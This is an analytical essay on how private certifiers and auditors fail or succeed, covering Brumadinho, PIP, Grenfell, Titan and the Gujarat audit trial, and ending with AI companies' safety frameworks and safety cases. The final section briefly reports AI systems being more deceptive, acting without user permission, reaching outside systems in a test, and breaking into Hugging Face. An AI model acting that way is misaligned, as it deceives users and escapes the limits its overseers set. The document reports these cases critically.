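Much of what is known about the certificate comes from the indictment by the Ministério Público de Minas Gerais, the state prosecution service. It contains accusations that no court has yet ruled on, but it reproduces many of the engineers' own messages.

In November 2017 a consultancy called Potamos told experts convened by Vale that the dam's undrained factor of safety was 1.06. Prosecutors allege that Vale's staff pressed Potamos to try methods that would give a better figure, then gave the work to TÜV SÜD. A third firm, Tractebel, relied on an older study when it signed the March 2018 declaration, because nobody had told it about Potamos's result. Tractebel began asking about the dam's condition in May, and Vale removed it from the job as well.

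TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for the tallest part of the dam. On 13 May, as this result was emerging, one of them wrote to colleagues that the factor would fall below the minimum of 1.3. Strictly speaking, the engineer wrote, they could not sign, and the whole mine would then have to stop. The engineer expected Vale to put them under heavy pressure. Another feared that Vale would blackmail them with a separate contract for surveys of its dams. The two companies signed that contract on 15 May, while the email exchange continued. It was worth 10.7 million reais, compared with about 95,000 reais for the September safety audit of Dam I. A TÜV SÜD manager asked whether Vale would bring in another company every time a dam failed an assessment, until it got the result it wanted.

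TÜV SÜD certified the dam anyway. In its September audit report, it compared the dam's safety factor of 1.09 with a minimum of 1.05 instead of 1.3, citing a 2015 paper by two engineers in the United States. The paper compares methods of calculating slope stability and does not propose a minimum for dams. One of the engineers told the Wall Street Journal that he was perplexed that anyone could read it as accepting such a low factor. According to the prosecutors, TÜV SÜD kept the 1.3 minimum for other Vale dams in the same period, all of which met it.

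The engineers had proper engineering arguments. Brazil's technical standard at the time left the minimum safety factor for undrained calculations to the designer's judgement and good practice, and the regulator set it at 1.3 only after the collapse. One engineer pointed out in the emails that their method came from data on real failures and might already include a margin. Another believed that much of the tailings could not liquefy. Applying a rule always takes some judgement of this kind, but poor data call for a larger margin, and TÜV SÜD knew its data were poor. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) describes an audit that relied on untrustworthy water-pressure readings, found every instrument for measuring tilt wrongly installed, and had no information on what might set off liquefaction.

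### Why the dam failed

Vale appointed a panel of four engineers to establish the physical cause. Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, concluded that the tailings had liquefied. The dam was steep and badly drained, so most of the tailings stayed loose and waterlogged. They were also more than half iron, which made them heavy, and rust had probably bonded the grains together. The bonds made the material stiff but brittle. It crept by a few centimetres a year at most, and heavy rain in late 2018 slightly weakened the drier layers near the top. The creep and the weakening together were enough to make the tailings liquefy.

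Vale was monitoring the dam with radar, tilt meters and water-pressure gauges, but no instrument gave a warning. Drone footage from a week earlier showed no sign of distress. The dam's operators could not have relied on a warning to start an evacuation, so the safety of the people below depended on the safety margin in the calculation.

When the Munich court first heard the case, TÜV SÜD's lawyers blamed the collapse on drilling and blasting, for which Vale was responsible (AP, 2021). Robertson's panel had ruled out both, since the nearest seismograph recorded no blast before the collapse and a simulated borehole did not bring the dam down. A Spanish engineering centre that later studied the failure for Brazilian federal prosecutors did consider drilling a possible trigger, so its role is still disputed. The answer affects how much of the blame belongs to Vale, but it matters less for judging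 the certificate, because a dam that a single borehole could destroy should not have been certified.

Potamos and TÜV SÜD both got results below the usual minimum of 1.3 for the Brumadinho dam, without taking account of the bonding between its grains. That minimum exists partly to cover things engineers don't know, and the dam's failure to meet it was a correct warning. The bonding is therefore a weak reason to call the collapse an epistemic accident, although the panel's chair told reporters that Vale knew about the high water but was less aware of the bonding, according to Claims Journal (2019).

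### The courts in 2026

TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its Brazilian unit followed the law and technical standards, that the dam was stable when the unit issued the declarations, and that officials who inspected it in November 2018 found no safety problem. The claim about stability is true in a narrow sense, since the safety factor of 1.09 was above 1.0 and the dam stood for another four months. In the 2018 emails, a manager described the declaration as based on a "photograph" of the dam at one moment, but the people eating lunch below it needed to know whether it was likely to remain standing.

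The company also argues that nobody has proved a causal link between its certificate and the collapse. The claimants reply that refusing the certificate would have led to warnings, restrictions and evacuations. Events after the disaster partly support the claimants. Prosecutors report that auditors withdrew declarations for several dams in the following weeks, and that the authorities then carried out evacuation plans.

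In Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million under Brazilian law. The court began questioning the company's engineers on 2 December 2026, and iG expects a decision in 2027. Munich's criminal prosecutors have been investigating since 2019 and expect to finish by early 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV Süd criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*.

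The criminal trial of Vale, TÜV SÜD and people from both companies opened in Belo Horizonte in February 2026. The court has planned 76 sessions, the last in May 2027, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho* (2026). In April a higher court revived the case against Vale's former chief executive, Agência Brasil (2026) reported. Vale has paid $55.9 million to settle US claims that it misled investors about the safety of its dams, without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023). Nearly eight years after the collapse, no court has decided whether the certifier is liable. A penalty this slow and uncertain probably does little to help an engineer resist immediate pressure from a client.

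### PIP and the duty to be suspicious

Unlike the certifier at Brumadinho, which knew the bad number, the certifier of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, apparently did not know that anything was wrong. PIP had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel from an American supplier, but for years it filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. Around 300,000 women received PIP implants before French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually frequent ruptures.

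European law required PIP to hire a notified body, a private certifier authorised by a government. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a separate company from TÜV SÜD. TÜV Rheinland examined the design documents and audited PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that every implant matched the approved design. Its auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 but did not test any implants. They always gave notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before they arrived.

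A German woman who had her implants removed sued TÜV Rheinland, and the German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what a notified body has to do. The EU court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But once a notified body has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all necessary steps to find out. The court left national law to determine when patients can claim damages. Germany's highest civil court dismissed the woman's claim that June because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had any such evidence.

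This rule is weak because an auditor who sees only what the manufacturer has prepared will rarely find grounds for suspicion. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland should have looked harder. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that decision in 2018. In 2021 the Paris court of appeal found the certifier negligent. Much of the argument was about PIP's purchases of the approved gel, which were far too small to fill the implants it was selling. An audit of a quality system normally covers how a company buys its materials. On this view, the auditors could have caught PIP without special powers by comparing the amount of gel it bought with the number of implants it sold.

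TÜV Rheinland has always said that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it, and a French criminal court treated it as one of the victims when it convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013. Both claims can be true, because the directive let a certifier do its job properly without ever learning what was inside an implant. Since 2021, the EU's medical device regulation has required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years, and to test samples or check them against the production records.

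### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread to the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the concrete tower with foam insulation and with cladding panels made of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Sir Martin Moore-Bick, the retired judge who led the public inquiry, published its final report in September 2024. He found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold these products.

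Arconic made the panels, which builders could rivet flat or fold into boxes called cassettes, the type used at Grenfell. In French fire tests in the mid-2000s, the cassettes did far worse than the flat panels. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier that manufacturers pay, issued a certificate for the panels in 2008 that did not distinguish between the two types. The inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger of the cassettes. Arconic denies misleading any certifier and rejects the claim that it sold an unsafe product.

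Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, needed to show that its product could be used on tall buildings, so it paid for a large fire test at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory privatised in 1997. The test wall failed in February 2014. It passed a second test in May, when it contained fire-resistant boards at critical points. The BRE's test report omitted the boards, and the inquiry found that BRE staff had been complicit in the omission. Kingspan, which made a small amount of the tower's insulation, had sold its product for years on the strength of a 2005 test of an earlier version. An association of local authority building inspectors then issued certificates for both products that overstated where builders could safely use them.

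Moore-Bick strongly criticised the certifiers, but he did not accuse the BBA of joining in the fraud. He found that it had not managed the conflict between attracting customers and investigating them rigorously. It tended to accommodate manufacturers, for instance when they were slow to hand over information. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, whose job was to check the certifiers, had much the same weakness. Its checks were not probing enough, and it relied too heavily on what the certifiers told it.

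Even an accurate certificate might not have saved the tower, because official guidance allowed panels on tall buildings if they met a standard called Class 0. That standard depended on small tests of how a material's surface burns, and aluminium does well in such tests whatever is behind it. In 2001 the BRE tested a whole wall of similar panels for the government. The panels met Class 0 but burned so violently that flames soon reached far above the test rig. The government did not publish the result or tighten the guidance. The law required outer walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, so a wall that followed the guidance could still be illegal.

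Reform has been slow. The government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new tall blocks of flats in 2018, and Parliament created a regulator for high-rise buildings in 2022. The government removed Class 0 from the guidance in March 2025. The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would test and certify products itself. In February 2025 the government agreed to a single regulator but rejected giving it the testing and certification role, arguing that a body that both issued certificates and policed them would have a new conflict of interest. It proposed tighter control of private certifiers instead. The high-rise regulator became a separate body in January 2026, as a first step towards the single regulator.

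The government's objection is reasonable, but private certifiers would still depend on manufacturers' fees. They would also still see only the tests that manufacturers choose to show them, unless the new rules force manufacturers to disclose failed tests.

### Ship classification and the Titan

Private certifiers have worked on ships for longer than on almost any other technology. Insurers in London began a register of ships' condition in 1760, and it grew into the first classification society. These societies publish rules for building ships, approve the drawings, survey the construction and inspect the ships regularly afterwards. Shipowners now pay for this, and a ship that loses its class usually loses its insurance too.

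Shipowners used to escape a strict society by moving to a lenient one, much as Vale is accused of doing with its auditors. The leading societies responded by agreeing that when a ship transfers, the old society must pass on its records and the new one must make sure the owner completes any overdue repairs. Under a rule like this, Tractebel would have seen the 1.06 before it signed. Port authorities also publish how often they detain ships from each society, so a lenient one risks its reputation.

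Classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships, can still make mistakes. The tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999 with a valid certificate, and the French courts convicted the Italian society that had issued it. Spain sued an American society in the US courts over the *Prestige*, which sank in 2002, and lost because it had not shown that the society was reckless. A certifier's liability for similar disasters can therefore depend on where the victims sue.

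The submersible *Titan* was not certified by a classification society. Its operator, the US company OceanGate, charged people to visit the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. On 18 June 2023 its hull imploded on the way to the wreck, killing all five people aboard. The hull was mostly carbon fibre, whereas submersibles for such depths usually have hulls of steel or titanium. Carbon fibre is light and strong but can weaken without visible signs as its layers separate.

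In 2018 dozens of people in the submersible industry urged OceanGate to have *Titan* classed. OceanGate refused, arguing in a blog post the next year that most accidents at sea come from operators' mistakes, which classification does little to prevent, and that explaining every new idea to outsiders was "anathema to rapid innovation". The argument about operators' mistakes is fair for ships in general, but OceanGate was also the only party checking its own operations.

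The US Coast Guard's investigators reported in August 2025 that the deaths were preventable. They blamed OceanGate's design, testing and maintenance, and a workplace in which people who raised concerns risked being fired. The director of marine operations lost his job in 2018 after criticising the hull. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, but it was slow to act and he eventually dropped the complaint. After a dive in July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang, and the hull's sensors began to give different readings. OceanGate did not investigate properly, kept diving, and left *Titan* outdoors through the following Canadian winter.

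A classification society would probably have stopped *Titan* at several points. It would have wanted proof that the hull could survive repeated dives, and it would have come back to inspect it. The usual rules did not cover carbon-fibre hulls for people at such depths, so a society might have refused to class *Titan* at all. Refusal would have been the right decision, though OceanGate would have called it a failure to keep up with innovation. Nothing forced OceanGate to apply for classification. It dived in international waters and called its paying passengers "mission specialists", which helped it stay outside US passenger rules. The Coast Guard's investigators recommended closing these gaps.

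*Titan* is a useful check on the other cases, which alone might suggest that certificates are worthless. TÜV SÜD's engineers at least worked out that the dam failed the usual minimum and worried about signing, whereas OceanGate's chief executive could dismiss the people who worried. Still, one implosion cannot show how much safer classification makes submersibles.

### Which failures a better certifier could have prevented

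Changing who paid the checker would have helped with only some of these failures, even though the company under review paid, or would have paid, in every case.

| Failure | Would a different payer have helped? | Would more access or power have helped? | Was the check aimed at the right thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brumadinho | Probably | Only a little, since the engineers already had the number | Yes |
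| PIP | Perhaps, by making auditors more curious | Yes, through surprise visits and tests of implants | No, it covered procedures and not the finished implants |
| Grenfell, insulation | Probably | Yes, if manufacturers had to disclose failed tests | Largely, though the wall tested was not the one on sale |
| Grenfell, Class 0 | No | No | No |
| *Titan* | There was no certifier to pay | Yes, if the law had required one | No ready-made rule covered the hull |

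Brumadinho is the clearest failure of incentives. The engineers ran the right test, got the right result, and wrote down why they should not sign. They would have had much less reason to look for a lower minimum safety factor if someone other than Vale had chosen them and they had not been competing for Vale's other work. Researchers have tested this kind of change on auditors in experiments, which give better evidence of its effect than a single dam failure.

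With Class 0, by contrast, the standard itself was at fault. An honest certifier with access to every document could have tested the surface of the panels, confirmed that they met Class 0 and approved them for a tower. Only someone with the authority to question the standard could have prevented that, and the government had the evidence it needed in 2001. For an extreme risk, this kind of failure is more worrying because it can happen without anyone inside the system doing anything wrong. It also needs a different remedy, which is to test the whole wall and publish the results.

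## Experiments and statistics on auditing

Economists have run experiments at ordinary factories that changed who paid the auditors, and other researchers have compared thousands of audits and inspections. No experiment can show whether the Brumadinho collapse would have happened if someone else had paid the auditors.

### Power's thesis and what would count against it

Doubts about auditing usually start from *The Audit Society*, by the accounting professor Michael Power (1999), which traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability. Auditors can't watch everything a hospital or a factory does, so they check its control systems. They look for a written procedure, a responsible manager and a record that somebody followed the procedure. Organisations learn to produce these records. Sometimes the paperwork has little connection to the real work, and sometimes people change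 the work to suit the audit, even if the work suffers. In both cases the audit reassures outsiders but gives them little information about the danger, which is why Power called audits "rituals of verification". The audits of PIP's quality system, in which nobody tested an implant, fit his description well.

It is hard to say what would refute Power's thesis, because a disaster at an audited company makes its audits look like empty rituals, but they may still have been empty if there was no disaster. The thesis implies, though, that audits change records more than they change what the records describe. Researchers can test that by randomly choosing which companies get a stricter audit, then having someone other than the auditor measure the pollution or count the injuries. Power is right about that kind of audit if only the paperwork improves, and wrong if the pollution falls. One such result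 would not refute the whole thesis, because he was describing a tendency.

Critics also asked how the effects of auditing persist and change. In response, *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) proposes a model in which creating a trail for auditors shapes the organisation.

### The Gujarat trial

The best test comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where in 1996 the High Court ordered yearly audits of highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. On paper, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

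*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably didn't take all the samples.

The researchers and the regulator took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that seemed to need this kind of audit, and randomly put about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010. It made four changes:

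1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

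The researchers also had the colleges secretly repeat the auditors' readings at some plants under the old system. The auditors had put only 7% of these plants above the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges put 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

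The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors, since the same firms behaved differently when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant.

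About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

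The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, probably because the regulator rarely punished smaller violations severely. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Honest audits gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think those readings were genuine, but the evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that auditors became more truthful.

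This counts against Power, because better auditing changed the plants' emissions. However, the Gujarat auditors measured the hazard itself, while Power was mostly concerned with audits of control systems. The trial shows that audits of a measurable hazard can become much more honest, but it provides little evidence about audits that check whether a company has a risk committee.

### Which changes did the work

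Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They think the changes depend on each other, because auditors could keep a higher fee without doing better work if nobody re-checked it, and random re-checks alone would still leave auditors dependent on a reputation for leniency to win the next contract.

The timing of the accuracy bonus provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonus began. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the bonus is the most likely explanation.

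The old system's three-year limit, which required plants to rotate auditors, did not prevent widespread false reporting, perhaps because a new auditor chosen by the plant has the same reason to please it as the last one. The researchers add that rotation can be costly where auditors need a long time to understand a client. That would apply far more to a reactor than to a textile mill.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a companion trial by the same researchers, in which Gujarat's own inspectors visited a random set of plants more often. These plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the rules. But the regulator found no more of the extreme polluters, and average pollution did not fall significantly. According to the project's grant record on Grantome, inspectors had to visit and threaten many additional plants to get a few to clean up.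 Power would have expected something like this result, in which the paperwork of enforcement grew much more than its effect.

*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software makes the assignments, so neither regulators nor auditors can choose who audits whom. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the research, attributes the reform partly to unusual local conditions. Courts and citizens were already pressing for cleaner industry, and even the plants and auditors agreed that the old system was not working. Regulators would face more resistance in a country where companies are happy with their auditors.

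India has since extended environmental auditing nationwide. Its August 2025 rules also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal analysis from Law and Other Things, warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility. It is too early to know whether the rules will reproduce the results of the trial, which researchers supervised closely.

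### Inspectors who reduce injuries

Studies of government inspections in the United States have found more encouraging results than those of the extra inspections in Gujarat. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some sites in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these sites with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected sites went on to have 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment or wages.

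An inspected employer might report fewer injuries without actually having fewer. Underreporting probably doesn't explain the whole result, because compensation costs fell more than the number of injuries, and those costs depend heavily on serious injuries, which are hard to hide.

The same team then studied a larger federal programme. The programme sent inspectors to workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. It chose some of these workplaces by lottery, which let the researchers estimate the effect of an inspection. In 2023 they reported that each inspection prevented an estimated 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a reduction of about 9%. They calculated that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many.

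These inspectors worked for the government and could impose fines. A private auditor who can only write a report might have less effect.

### Factory auditors and the people who pay them

Global brands often send private auditors to their suppliers to check for unsafe buildings, excessive hours and child labour. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit, and when the team had visited that supplier before. Teams with less training or experience also reported fewer, as did all-male teams.

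This evidence supports outside payment, rotation and training, but less firmly than an experiment would. Nobody repeated the audits to find out how many violations there really were. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from other suppliers, and a team may find fewer violations on its second visit partly because the factory has fixed those found on the first.

In a related study, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved conditions more when auditors were highly trained or the monitoring programme took a cooperative approach, and most when both were true. Auditors can therefore be independent of a supplier without being hostile to it. They may achieve more by explaining how to fix a problem, such as a blocked fire exit, than by only recording it.

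Car emissions tests provide further evidence on what happens when customers can choose their inspector. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 US testing stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The study was not an experiment either, but its results are what we would expect if drivers shop around for an easy pass.

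Writers on AI have begun to draw on this research. Stein and colleagues cite the Gujarat and supplier studies on the value of independent auditors, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for urgent work to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

### Whether certified companies are safer

Certificates for safety management are a fairer test of Power's thesis, because the certifier checks a company's procedures rather than its injuries. The best-known standard of this kind, OHSAS 18001, required a company to identify hazards, set safety goals, train staff and review its own progress. The international standard ISO 45001 has replaced it.

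In a 2024 paper, Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel matched certification records with US government injury data and estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. Companies choose when to seek a certificate, so some of the reduction may come from managers who had already decided to take safety seriously. The result is still evidence that checking a management system can sometimes improve safety.

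An earlier study of ISO 9001, the quality management standard, had a less favourable result. David Levine and Toffel compared nearly 1,000 certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones. The certified companies grew faster and were more likely to report no injuries, but the researchers found no evidence that their total injury costs changed. Perhaps a management standard reduces only the harms it is aimed at, but two studies are too few to be sure.

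Perrow blamed normal accidents on complexity and tight coupling. Chris Lo and colleagues (2014) studied 211 US manufacturers certified to OHSAS 18001 and found that certification improved safety performance more where operations were more complex and tightly coupled. This suggests that formal safety management can be useful where Perrow was most pessimistic. But the study covered everyday performance at manufacturers and included too few disasters, if any, to show whether certification prevents them.

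### Texas City and the wrong kind of safety

These studies all measured outcomes that happen often, such as cut hands and dirty water. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows why good results on such outcomes may not mean that a company is controlling its largest dangers.

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a tall tower that separated flammable liquids filled it far too full. One instrument showed the level falling when it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid overflowed into an old-fashioned relief system and shot out of a chimney open to the air, forming a cloud of vapour that exploded. The blast injured about 180 people and killed 15 contractors who were in or near temporary offices that BP had put close to the unit.

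According to the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, the refinery's injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history. Yet three workers died there that year. The chimney had also released flammable material at least eight times in the previous decade. Two months before the explosion, consultants who had surveyed the staff told managers that many employees feared being killed at work.

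Safety engineers distinguish personal safety, which means preventing falls, burns and similar accidents to individuals, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. Handrails and safety glasses improve personal safety but do not fix a faulty level gauge. Managers who watch only the injury rate may therefore think a refinery is getting safer while its instruments deteriorate.

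BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five US refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of good process safety. It also criticised BP's audits, which are a clear example of the problem Power described. They mainly checked whether the required management systems existed and met legal requirements, and BP did not appear to use them to find out whether the systems were working.

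The Chemical Safety Board made a similar criticism of the federal workplace safety agency, which concentrated its planned inspections on sites with high injury rates and so had less attention left for rare catastrophes. Levine and colleagues found such inspections effective. Both findings can be right, because the inspections reduced ordinary injuries but were not designed to find a refinery with a low injury rate and a dangerous chimney.

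Like other accident inquiries, the Texas City investigations show that a plant can have a low rate of worker injuries and still control the risk of explosions poorly, but they don't show how often this happens. Careful managers may well prevent both kinds of accident.

### Why nobody can run the same trial on disasters

Explosions are too rare to serve as the outcome in a repeat of the Gujarat trial. Suppose that one plant in 10,000 explodes each year, and that a better audit would halve the risk. With 1,000 plants in each group, the trial would have to run for about 450 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Over that time, researchers could expect about 45 explosions under the old audit and 23 under the new one.

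Researchers have to reason about extreme risks from smaller harms, and some findings apply better than others. The Gujarat auditors could find out the truth but had a reason not to report it. The engineers at Brumadinho were in much the same position, so the changes tested in Gujarat would plausibly have helped there too. But this finding does not help when the auditor sincerely shares the maker's mistake, which was Downer's worry.

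Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to apply to extreme risks. In Gujarat, a college could check an auditor's reading by taking another water sample. Nobody can run a similar check on a claim that a reactor will melt down less than once in a million years. A regulator could instead pay reviewers for agreeing with a second reviewer, but this would also reward them when both held the same false belief.

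One way around this is to test reviewers on problems with known answers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could plant errors in a practice safety case and count how many each reviewer finds. This would only show how well reviewers catch the kinds of error someone thinks to plant, but regulators usually know less than that about their reviewers.

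### Which reforms rest on evidence

The table separates what researchers have measured on ordinary harms from the case for using each reform against extreme risks.

| Reform | Evidence on ordinary harms | Case for using it against extreme risks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses and pays the auditor | Good: a randomised trial, though only as part of a package, and studies of supplier audits and car tests | Fairly good where the auditor can measure or calculate the danger, but otherwise an analogy |
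| Others re-check a random sample of the work | Good, from the same trial and package | Fairly good for measurements and calculations, weak for shared beliefs |
| Auditors earn more for accuracy | Moderate: a jump in reported pollution when the bonus began | Analogy, unless somebody knows the right answer |
| Auditors rotate | Weak: returning teams report less, but a rotation rule did not prevent false reports in Gujarat | Analogy, and new auditors may not understand a complex system |
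| Auditors get more training | Moderate: supplier studies, but no trial | Analogy, though a plausible one |
| Inspectors visit more often | Mixed: fewer injuries in the US, little effect on pollution in Gujarat | Analogy, and visits may go to the wrong sites |
| Certifiers check safety management | Moderate: fewer injuries after certification | Weak, since the Baker panel found that BP's systems could exist without working |
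| Reviewers judge whether controls on major hazards are adequate | No trials | Accident inquiries and engineering argument |

The last reform in the table matters most for extreme risks but has the least experimental support. Regulators could test it without waiting for disasters by randomly assigning different kinds of reviewer to refineries and comparing the number of leaks over the following years. Since 2010 the American Petroleum Institute has had a standard for counting leaks and other failures to contain dangerous materials, which happen much more often than explosions. Leaks are an imperfect guide to explosions, but a much better one than injuries.

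## Artificial intelligence: the rules, standards and outside reviewers in place

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, write most of the safety standards for those models, and their own staff do most of the checking. Laws in the European Union and California now require these companies to publish and follow their standards. The US federal government has forced two models off the market but has not published the rules it applies. Outsiders also review frontier models, mostly on terms they negotiate with the companies.

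### The standards companies write for themselves

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies had one by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. Most frameworks cover chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model-testing non-profit METR, lists other features they tend to share, such as a timetable for tests and conditions for halting development.

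OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has two frameworks. It wrote the newer one, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers severe harms, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. In outline, it works like this:

1. OpenAI defines tiers of capability. A model in the second biological and chemical tier could give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model in the third could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.
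2. Before a release, OpenAI runs tests that approximate these capabilities. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a tier, but a high score does not prove that it has.
3. Staff weigh the scores against other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and decide which tier it belongs in.
4. They add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. If it exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI does not release the model.

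OpenAI's framework gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk, and it describes the decision about tiers as a "holistic judgment". Aviation regulators do set a figure, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, though nobody can confirm it by testing. Without a similar figure for AI, an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken its own rule, although such a figure might be falsely precise because nobody has a reliable way to estimate it. The framework also says only that OpenAI "may" ask external experts for their views.

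The older document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, forbids the release of a model with "High" capabilities until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. The people who can overrule the safety advice also run the business, an arrangement the US Navy avoids in its submarine programme.

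AI companies do sometimes stop their own releases. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to act without the user's permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But a company can also change the standards it sets for itself. That August OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Rules often improve after an incident, as the FAA's inspection orders did after the Aloha accident, but those orders came from a regulator, while OpenAI was revising its own rules.

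### OpenAI's safety cases

In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. OpenAI's response included safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. British regulators have required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve.

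Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers include a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Training should pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI wants records of its agents' actions stored so that nobody can alter them, and that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

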